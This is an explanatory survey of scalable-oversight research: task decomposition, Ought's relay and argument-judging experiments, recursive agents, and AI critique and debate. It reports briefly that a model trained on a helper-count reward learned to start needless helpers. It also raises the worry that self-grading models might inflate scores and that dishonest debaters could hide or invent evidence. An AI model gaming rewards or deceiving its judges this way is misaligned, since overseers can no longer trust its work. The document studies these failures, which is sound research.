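Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the idea predates their work. In 1977 Walter Savitch gave Turing machines recursive subroutines with their own workspaces, and the main result can also be proved from a 1981 theorem by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. Yang and colleagues add a proof that a language model of fixed size can carry out each worker's part.

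The gain in context requires far more of other resources. The chain of calls can be as deep as the computation is long, so a trillion-step computation may need a stack of about a trillion contexts. Workers also repeatedly answer the same questions, because none of them remembers what the others asked. The bound on the number of calls grows as 4^t for a computation of t steps, which is about a trillion for t = 20. Storing every answer for reuse would reduce the total from doubly exponential in S to exponential, but the basic model doesn't store answers.

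Long inputs are a separate problem. The theorem assumes that S is at least as large as the input, and recursion can't shorten the text that a worker has to read. If the answer is one sentence in a million words, some worker must still get access to that sentence. Christiano's scheme with an external memory provides that access, but the basic recursive model doesn't.

### Puzzles and a very small Go board

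Yang and colleagues also trained models to work this way. They first tested the models on logic puzzles based on satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of choices meets a list of conditions. In one puzzle, several scientists each decide whether to join a project. The model opens a context to try the case in which Alice joins. In that case, one condition requires Carol to join and another requires her not to, so the context returns "No". The model then tries the case in which Alice stays out, finds a similar contradiction and concludes that the puzzle has no solution.

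They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on worked searches from easy and medium puzzles, then tested it on 100 new puzzles at each level. The training data included no hard puzzles, which have 31 to 50 conditions.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| Recursive model | 98% | 95% | 64% |

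The comparison favors recursion because the small model was trained on the right search procedure, while the larger models only received a prompt. The table therefore can't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of training. The 64% result on hard puzzles is also modest, and with 100 puzzles, its margin of error is about nine points either way.

The second test was fairer because it gave every method the same training. The task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a small network from scratch on the same searches by an exact solver. The first copy wrote each search as a single transcript, the second did the same but replaced finished parts with their results, and the third used recursive calls. A position counted as correct only if the model predicted every token of the solver's search.

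| Method | Searches like those in training | Longer searches | Longest active context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transcript | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| Transcript with deletions | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 tokens |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 tokens |

The three methods are much closer when scored only on the final verdict of win or loss on familiar positions, at 96.9%, 96.5% and 99.2%. Yang and colleagues give these figures little weight because a model can reach the right verdict through an invalid search. When they counted only verdicts backed by a legal and consistent search, the scores were 81.6%, 90.6% and 96.9%.

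The 38.5% looks better given that the searches averaged about 316 contexts each. If all had been of average length and mistakes were independent, the model must have handled about 99.7% of contexts perfectly. Even so, most of the long searches contained a mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread from subtasks to the final answer, but point out that the same is true of one long transcript. Recursion at least deletes a subtask's scratch work, so a mistake there can do harm only through the answer the subtask returns.

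The same group's later paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tests whether limiting what a model sees helps it learn, besides saving space. On problems like those in training, it helped only a little, since a model that read the whole transcript caught up once it had enough data. On longer problems, that model's accuracy collapsed while the recursive model stayed accurate. A model that sees the whole transcript can learn shortcuts that a worker given only the subproblem can't, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training.

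### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't settle Yudkowsky's challenge, because its workers are the kind he ruled out. They apply a table of rules to symbols without needing to know what the machine is computing. Yang and colleagues also build the table into the model's parameters, so their result covers problems for which somebody has, or could have, an algorithm. It doesn't explain how a group would find that algorithm, and nobody has such a table for writing a good textbook on relativity.

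A group with exponential time could, in principle, try every possible text of a given length and keep the best, but it would need a reliable test of quality. Workers who know algebra could check that one equation follows from another, but it is much less clear how they could check that a paragraph would help a student understand gravity. Computation also cannot supply missing information. The group cannot work out the value of f for a string of 86,401 bits, however long it calculates, because that value was never part of the input.

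Unlike the workers in the proof, people also sometimes misread digits and give different replies to the same question. Even flawless people would need about 32,000 years to complete a chain of a trillion steps at one second per step. Adding more people wouldn't help, because each step has to wait for the one before.

For experiments with people, Christiano was most interested in a more ordinary obstacle, a concept slightly too complicated for any one member of the group to grasp. He thought the usual ways of collaborating mostly fail to address it, and suggested studying it with people who each have about an hour to work. In the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, one participant thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break down tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without acting as transistors, and hoped for good demonstrations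 within a year or two. Two years later, the same participant reported reasonable progress on easier questions, including some in physics, but much slower progress than they had hoped.

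## Does dividing up a task work in practice?

Between September and November 2018, the research organisation Ought asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical problems in relay. Each had ten minutes before handing over to a new volunteer who hadn't seen any of the work. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

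### Ten minutes each

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and could check their answers on the website. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

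Four out of 40 is low by comparison, but many of the problems got little time. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the chains had five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone. They concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for players who are new to it, and thought players might improve with practice.

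The longest chain, of 41 players, is more informative. The players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress. But one line of their code recorded the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and a fairly large program, which was hard to do in ten minutes and would have been just as hard for another player.

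One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of failed attempts with no clear next step, and needing the whole ten-minute turn to read it. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer could write without understanding the rest of the problem.

Relay doesn't produce such jobs by itself, because the players work on the whole problem one after another. In 2019 Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, which arranges the subtasks in a tree and shows each worker only one of them.

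### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought also tried dividing up the checking of work. In Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by giving subclaims and short quotes to support each subclaim. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

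The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw a single step. Some decided whether the quotes supported a subclaim. Others assumed the subclaims were true and decided whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim passed only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 69% |

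These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' ratings, and the threshold for the combined rating, after seeing the data. Under two other settings, accuracy on the full arguments was 59% and 55%. There were only 49 full arguments, so the gap between 65% and 69% amounts to about two of them. Ought didn't claim that the extra level helped.

At the most favourable setting, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Requiring every step to pass tends to have this effect, because each extra step is another chance to reject a sound argument. Ought preferred this kind of error because it most wanted to keep false claims out, but an overseer who rejects more than half of good work isn't a very useful source of training signal.

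Ought then looked at nine false claims that had passed under a more ordinary setting. In eight, the judges had overlooked that some evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them showed that the political statement excited him, and in fact he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

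The opposing expert could answer only with quotes, so they could not point out what an argument left out. Some evidence that did exist was also too spread out to quote. Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the review did call them "kids" and "brats". Other remarks showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but these were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only 200. The drug summary that omits the one unfavourable trial has much the same problem, except that here dividing up the argument helped to hide the omission.

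Ought suggested simplifying each step, building larger trees, and letting the opposing expert write rebuttals in plain words, but it hadn't yet tested any of these changes. Its own staff chose the claims and were told to pick ones that suited a small tree, so the results might have been worse with harder claims.

### Is a tree of helpers a bureaucracy?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the world is already full of evidence on this question, so nobody needs to wait for better experiments. He called HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, he argued, yet the results are still poor, so filling the tree with well-meaning people wouldn't fix the problem. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were usually kinder.

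Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But anyone who relies on division as the main way to make AI safe has to divide nearly every problem that comes up, then divide the subproblems, and so on. One subproblem that people can't divide may ruin the result.

He also described how a tree of honest workers could produce a bad answer. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and instead argues persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the worker one level up is persuaded, they pass the message on. A very large tree generates many such messages, and the ones people are most likely to pass on reach the top, whether or not they are true.

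Wei Dai replied that economists explain wasted effort in organisations by people having different interests. Copies of one person would mostly share the same interests, so much of the waste might disappear. Wentworth disagreed, because members of a group with one goal still have to find out what resources each part of the work takes and who contributed what. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems.

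Another participant gave an example from the pandemic. He and his housemates trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating what everybody was allowed to do, until they put a price on each unit of infection risk. The price helped because nobody knew how much an outing mattered to somebody else. Copies working on different parts of a problem would also not know how much something mattered to one another.

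Rohin Shah was more hopeful about copies of a model. A human organisation has to train every employee in its procedures, while developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. There could also be far more copies than employees. If every agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) workers. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if so much depended on them, researchers should make testing them on people a high priority. The argument from numbers did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

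Shah had also predicted, before anyone played the relay game, that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns, so he didn't see the result as much evidence against amplification. In the same debate, another defender of amplification agreed that it might work even if nobody could ever show a small group of newcomers solving the hardest exercises in a textbook. That may be right, but then failures with people are only weak evidence against the method, and its supporters need another way to test whether it works.

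An engineer raised the most practical objection. He agreed that ten people can design a better device than one, but in his experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. The best fix for a problem with a laser might be to change the software, or to discover that the customer never needed what was in the specification. A worker who sees only the laser can't find either fix. The engineer expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

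### A manual for the workers

William Saunders, one of the researchers behind Ought's argument experiment, thought it was a mistake to picture HCH as a crowd of strangers hired online, because that picture leaves out the design of the whole system. In it, Bob receives a question, asks a few subquestions and returns an answer, and people trust the result because Bob means well and reasons like a human. But well-meaning Bobs could still hand control to some unsafe process without noticing.

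He also described two other setups. In the first, a team of safety researchers writes a table of 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions for each and a simple program that combines the replies. No person answers anything at run time, so trust in the table depends on the team's preparation and tests. In the second, the team writes a manual on how to divide questions safely, trains Bob to follow it and checks his work. The team uses Bob mainly because the full table would be too long to write, just as it is easier to train a translator than to list every ten-word English sentence with its German translation.

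This changes how much we can learn from the relay. Its players had no manual and were still inventing basic habits, such as marking which notes the next player could skip. A team that had practised for a year might do far better. The drawback is that the researchers must now anticipate the mistakes themselves, which the original proposal had seemed to avoid. Saunders partly accepted this, but pointed out that a person following a manual can still notice a misspelled question and answer it sensibly.

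### Summarising a book from summaries

Language models let researchers test division on texts too long for a model to read at once. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time. The system cut a book into short sections and summarised each one. It then joined the summaries and summarised the combined text, repeating this until it had a single summary of the book.

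People trained the model by writing example summaries and comparing the model's attempts. To judge a summary near the top of the tree, they read the summaries below it instead of the book, so a comparison that would have taken many hours took much less time. This is amplification in the full sense, because the model's earlier summaries helped people grade its later ones.

In the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's from 1 to 7. Only about 5% of the model's summaries matched the quality of the human ones. Many read like a list of events. Dividing up the task probably contributed to this. A detail in chapter two that matters only in chapter thirty looks unimportant when chapter two is summarised on its own, and if the summary leaves it out, no later step can restore it.

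A current model can read a whole novel at once. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, roughly twice the length of a 100,000-word novel. But a model may use a long text badly even when it fits. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Recursive Language Models described earlier, note that frontier models can now reliably find one phrase in more than a million tokens, but struggle with far shorter texts if the answer depends on nearly every line. In their tests, GPT-5 did consistently better with recursive calls once the text was longer than about 16,000 tokens. The main reason to divide a text has therefore shifted from making it fit to giving each part enough attention.

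### Dividing a text without special training

Recursive Language Models search a text with code and call subagents on pieces of it. In the main tests, GPT-5 had instructions on how to delegate but no training in it. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several other ways to handle long texts. In the table below, one column covers research questions whose answers lay in a few of 1,000 documents, and the other covers questions that required labelling nearly every entry in a long list.

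| System | Research questions (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling (131,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (text too long) | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 with periodic summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 |
| Recursive Language Model, no subagents | 88.0 | 36.0 |
| One level of subagents | 91.3 | 56.0 |
| Three levels of subagents | 92.0 | 58.0 |

Subagents added little on the research questions, and an ordinary coding agent did slightly better without Zhang and colleagues' scheme. Once the model can search the documents, it only has to read a few of them. Subagents helped more on the labelling questions, where the model could have them read each entry instead of falling back on keyword searches, as it tended to do without them.

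Extra levels can also spread a weak model's mistakes. On the labelling questions, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 with one level of subagents but 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's frequent coding errors, which the subagents repeat in their own code.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 selected runs by a much larger one. Its scores on the four main tests rose by a median of 28%, although the runs came from unrelated tasks. The training covered only the coordinator's work. The small model needed less help answering subquestions, because that is much like answering any other question.

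### Training a model to delegate

In May 2026, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues went further in *Recursive Agent Optimization* and trained the coordinator and its helpers together by reinforcement learning. The coordinator and helpers are all copies of one model. Each copy can call a function that starts another with a goal and a blank context. Several copies can run at once, and each returns its result to the copy that started it.

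Each copy earns a reward for its own task and can earn a bonus for its helpers' success:

R = s + λ × (average s of its direct helpers).

Here s measures success from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. If λ is 0.4, a copy that succeeds along with three of its four helpers earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only where the untrained model delegated too little.

Using the average matters. When the reward was instead based on the number of successful helpers, the model learned to start many helpers on easy, unnecessary jobs, which is another example of Goodhart's law. After 40 training steps, its success at the real task fell sharply.

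They compared the result with the same model trained as a single agent. The crafting tasks come from a text game in which making an item may first require making its ingredients, and their ingredients in turn. The transcripts are of long Dungeons & Dragons sessions. Answering the web questions takes a chain of searches. The times cover only tasks on which both versions had some success.

| Task | Single agent | With delegation | Time (seconds) |
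|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, 8,000-token context | 24% | 95% | 7.1 and 9.9 |
| Crafting, ample context | 73% | 96% | 35.7 and 19.8 |
| Hardest crafting tasks, ample context | 20% | 88% | 180.0 and 73.3 |
| Game transcripts (average score) | 20.3 | 32.0 | 12.6 and 175.4 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 13.3 and 233.0 |

The crafting results are the most convincing, because the single agent did much worse even when its context was large enough to hold the whole task. Both versions had trained only on tasks of medium difficulty. The other comparisons are weaker. On the transcripts, the single agent trained with a 32,000-token context, too small for even the shortest transcript, so it learned to rely on keyword searches. The web test had only 50 questions; the single agent answered 12 and the delegating agent answered 20.

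A reward for completing subtasks doesn't depend on whether they were worth doing, so a model can earn full marks by giving its helpers easy jobs. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues tried to improve both how a model grades its helpers and how it divides the work.

In their method, a copy that delegates a subtask must write a rubric before the helper starts, so that it can't fit the rubric to the helper's work. The rubric is a short list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. The same model later grades the work against these criteria. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the grades are 1, 0.5 and 0, the helper earns 0.65. It earns nothing if it didn't complete the subtask.

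A model that writes its own exams could learn to write easy ones. Lyu and colleagues therefore have several copies attempt the same subtask, and an outside checker marks which attempts succeeded. For each pair of a success and a failure, the rubric incurs a penalty of

max(0, δ − s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ is its score for the success, s₀ its score for the failure and δ the gap it should leave between them. If δ is 0.2 and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. A rubric that gives everybody high marks is penalised on every pair.

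If the whole task succeeds, each decision to delegate also earns a reward equal to the share of the tree's end points that lie beneath it. A helper whose branch contains four of ten end points therefore earns its parent 0.4. This discourages delegating trivial subtasks, but the measure is crude, because by the formula alone a copy that passed its entire task to one helper would earn the maximum.

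Lyu and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on crafting and on TextWorld-Sync, a text game in which several agents share resources and must coordinate.

| Method | Crafting | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no extra training | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Delegation allowed, no extra training | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Best trained single agent | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
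| Rubrics, untrained | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubrics, trained | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained rubrics and delegation reward | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Letting the model delegate helped very little until it had learned how to do so. Rubrics helped reliably only after training had made them agree with the outside checker. On the coordination game, the full method also needed about a quarter as many calls to an outside AI judge as Recursive Agent Optimization did. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that one small model and two artificial games are a narrow test, and that a model that grades itself might still learn to inflate its scores.

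### Who did the checking

People graded the book summaries, but not the delegated work in these later experiments. A program checked every crafted item. For the transcripts and the web questions, the final answers were already known, and GPT-5-mini judged the helpers. In the coordination game, a program decided whether the whole task succeeded, and another AI model judged the parts, either to reward the helpers directly or to train the rubrics.

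The results therefore show that a model can do more by dividing its work, but not that people can oversee it better. A delegating agent might even be harder to oversee, since it averaged 694 steps on the hardest crafting tasks, compared with 252 for the single agent. A person could read the plain-language rubrics, but the experiments didn't measure whether that would help anyone catch a mistake. To find out, researchers would have to give the subtasks to human raters and see whether their judgements improved.

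### What makes a task divide well

Delegation helps most clearly when the parts of a task are independent. In Gandhi and colleagues' crafting tasks, one copy could make planks while another made rope, so 84% of the calls for help ran at the same time as others. Delegation could therefore take nearly three times as many steps and still finish sooner. In the web research, each search depended on the last, so fewer than 2% of calls ran in parallel and delegation took about 18 times as long. It still increased the number of questions answered, so delegation can help even when steps depend on each other.

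How a task is divided matters more when its parts share resources. Lyu and colleagues' reward for delegation made no real difference to crafting, but it raised the success rate on the hardest coordination tasks from about 5% to 23%.

A worker must also be able to start each part with few facts and return a short result. For example, a test for prime numbers needs only a number and returns yes or no. The impression left by two paragraphs of a film review can't be summarized so briefly, and Ought's experts couldn't convey it in a few quotes. Half of the 12 true claims that judges wrongly rejected rested on evidence that was ambiguous or indirect in this way.

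Each part of a divided task should be checkable without the rest. This wasn't true of the program in the relay, because every player could read the faulty line but couldn't see the fault without knowing what the program was for. The parts of the mathematical toy tasks of 2018 were easy to check separately. When a part can't be checked, its errors are passed up the tree and treated as finished answers.

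Even when a task has all these features, a group can't benefit from them unless it can find where to divide the task. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of connected subproblems. With a Recursive Language Model, its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. With added hints on how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0% on mathematics and 46.0% on computer science, both higher than the model alone. The theorem on recursion likewise assumes that somebody already has a procedure to follow.

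Gandhi and colleagues note that most of their subtasks were smaller versions of the original task. Real projects also need different kinds of subtasks, such as finding information, writing code, testing it and deciding what it should do. Designing a transit system involves this variety, so it would be hard to divide even if its lines didn't affect one another.

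## Do AI critiques and debates help people judge hard work?

To test whether AI help makes people better judges, researchers need tasks that those people can't judge alone but for which somebody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a setup called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts check the results at the end.

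### Non-experts with a chatbot

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has read more medical research than any doctor, but it has also read outdated studies and a lot of nonsense. People with no medical training would try to make it give only good advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up, and doctors would then grade the advice. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with an AI system that surpassed all experts, except that here the researchers can find out what went wrong and try again. The researchers want a method that works on the first attempt, so that they no longer need the experts.

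Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. In one task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. In the other, they had five minutes to answer each question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

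| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, which scored higher than people alone. The participants devised their own ways to check the model's answers. On the exams, they asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that the model couldn't just stick to its earlier answers. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. They came to trust the model's facts but not its long chains of reasoning.

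The experiment had only five people per task, and the researchers excluded the best performer on each of the two tasks. Those two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they weren't the non-experts the design requires. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would. Even with this feedback, when the remaining four people's combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

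Suitable tasks have become harder to find as models have improved. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) considered more than forty existing tests, and a common reason for rejecting one was that models already scored close to the maximum.

### Training a model to find fault

In a chat, the person has to think of the right questions. A critique model instead reads a piece of work and lists its flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one on short summaries, each covering a single aspect of a passage, in three steps:

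1. People wrote summaries, and the model learned to write similar ones.
2. People wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the model learned to write critiques too.
3. People marked which of the model's critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict their verdicts.

In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. A reader who knows the story can confirm this in seconds, but might not have noticed the omission without the critique.

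The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer passages. Some saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the most promising first, and could adopt any of them with a click. This group found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They found flaws in 78% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54% for people working alone.

People who raise more criticisms with a model's help may be accepting whatever it suggests rather than judging better. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The summary writers also judged the reviewers' other objections, and considered about the same share valid with help (71%) as without (73%). So the critiques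 did help, although assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

### What a model detects but doesn't state

A model may detect that an answer is poor without explaining why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two methods of choosing between them. In the first, the model picked the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person picked the answer with the less serious valid criticism. If the first method chooses better answers, the model's ratings must contain information that its critiques leave out.

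For summaries, the critiques did worse than the ratings, and the gap didn't shrink as models got larger. Logic puzzles showed the same gap, but for addition and reading questions the critiques did better than the ratings. One possible explanation for the summaries is that the model recognised the style of a careless writer and guessed that the summary had a flaw, without knowing what it was.

Even an unintentional gap between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it mentions is a problem for an overseer who relies on critiques. A model might rate the earlier summary of drug research, which leaves out the one unfavourable trial, as probably flawed but then criticise its punctuation. The overseer would need to know which trial is missing, and a larger model might not name it.

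### Real flaws and invented ones

OpenAI later tried critiques on the kind of work its contractors were already grading. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. In one comment, CriticGPT pointed out a flaw in a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder named "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also have passed.

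Most of the training relied on planted bugs. Contractors added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, described it as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The rest of the process was ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model trained on these rankings.

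The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time. That test was more favorable to people, because it included only bugs that a person had already caught.

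CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did and raised more trivial complaints. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique objects to, and λ is a number the researchers set. Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 with two objections and another scores 1.4 with five. With λ at 0.1 the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9, and with λ at 0.3 the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training signal, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each.

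When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were more complete than the contractors' unaided reviews, but not more complete than CriticGPT's critiques alone. The edited critiques did contain fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing bad objections.

This filtering matters more when most of the work is sound. Suppose one program in ten has a serious bug, and a critic flags 90% of the faulty programs and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it flags 90 faulty ones and 270 sound ones, so three in four alarms are false, which a test using only faulty code would not show.

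The researchers got similar results when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater looked at such data without critiques, the figure was 6%. Checking the answers CriticGPT flagged was therefore a much better use of a reviewer's time than rechecking answers at random, even though about three quarters of the flags didn't justify a substantially lower rating. Part of the gain came from choosing which answers to recheck, which may help even if the critique's explanation doesn't.

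McAleese and colleagues didn't train a new version of ChatGPT on the improved ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that this could fail if a critic introduced consistent biases. Raters who all followed the same critic could then share its mistakes.

### AI review in current practice

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained pieces of code. By 2026, developers were using AI to review whole projects, as in Sumner's port of Bun and at the company that He and colleagues followed. Neither case showed how much the AI was amplifying human reviewers rather than replacing them, because neither compared people's judgements with and without the AI's comments.

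The two uses can look the same from outside, since in both a model comments on a change and a person approves it. They differ in whether the person could defend the decision afterwards. To find out which use it has, a company could plant bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did, and count how many its reviewers catch with and without the comments. It couldn't learn this from faster approvals.

### Is a flaw easier to see once somebody points it out?

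Critiques can help only if checking an objection is easier than finding it. This is true of the folder bug, because anyone who knows how the check works can test it with "/safedir2". It is also true of the logic puzzles that Saunders and colleagues used. A puzzle may have many conditions, but a critique names one that the answer breaks, so the reader has to check only that one.

The evidence is less encouraging for more open-ended work. Saunders and colleagues found that people comparing two critiques of a summary agreed with one another about 75% of the time, which is about as often as when they compared two summaries. We would expect people to agree more often about critiques if critiques were much easier to judge than summaries. The researchers also warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

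McAleese and colleagues ran into this problem too. Their raters agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug, which nobody has in real use. Critics trained only on unaltered code, for which there was no such description, were much worse.

Sometimes an objection is no easier to check than the work itself. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering hard economic questions, and those answers may depend on climate predictions. A critic could correctly object that the plan relies on a doubtful growth forecast, but the overseer would still have to decide whether the forecast was doubtful.

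People can also fail to recognise a correct answer when they are shown it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short explanation. When the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about deception and 16% on one about values, which is worse than guessing at random among three answers.

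A critique therefore seems to help most when it points the person to something they can check for themselves, such as a line of code to run or a quotation to look up. Otherwise, they have to judge the critique with the same limited knowledge that made the work hard to judge.

### Two models and a judge

One remedy is to have somebody criticise the critique. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides who is right. The judge's verdict is the training signal. They hoped that the side telling the truth would have an advantage, because it could expose a lie by pointing out the flaw in it.

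*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. One model wrote the change, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on outside software. The first cites that software's manual, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the change.

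Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most people who use AI are in this judge's position, since they have one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. In the experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When judges get a consultancy wrong, it is often because the consultant has obscured the relevant evidence and no opponent can bring it up.

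### Judges who haven't read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text.

| | Model as judge | Person as judge |
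|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues imitated training for approval by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge would probably find most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. In debate, the side with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill than the other side. This is probably the best evidence for debate so far, since it suggests that an overseer could reward winning without rewarding deception.

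Human judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than those who only read the debate. When people judged a debate wrongly, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, most often by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy further. But these results depended on the program that verified the quotations, because without it a dishonest debater could have made up a different story and the judge would have had no way to know.

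### Judges who lack the skill

An overseer who hasn't read a document could, in principle, read it, but one who doesn't understand the mathematics can't learn it in an afternoon. The second situation is closer to what people would face with a superhuman system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore covered both. It used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with language models of different strengths as judges.

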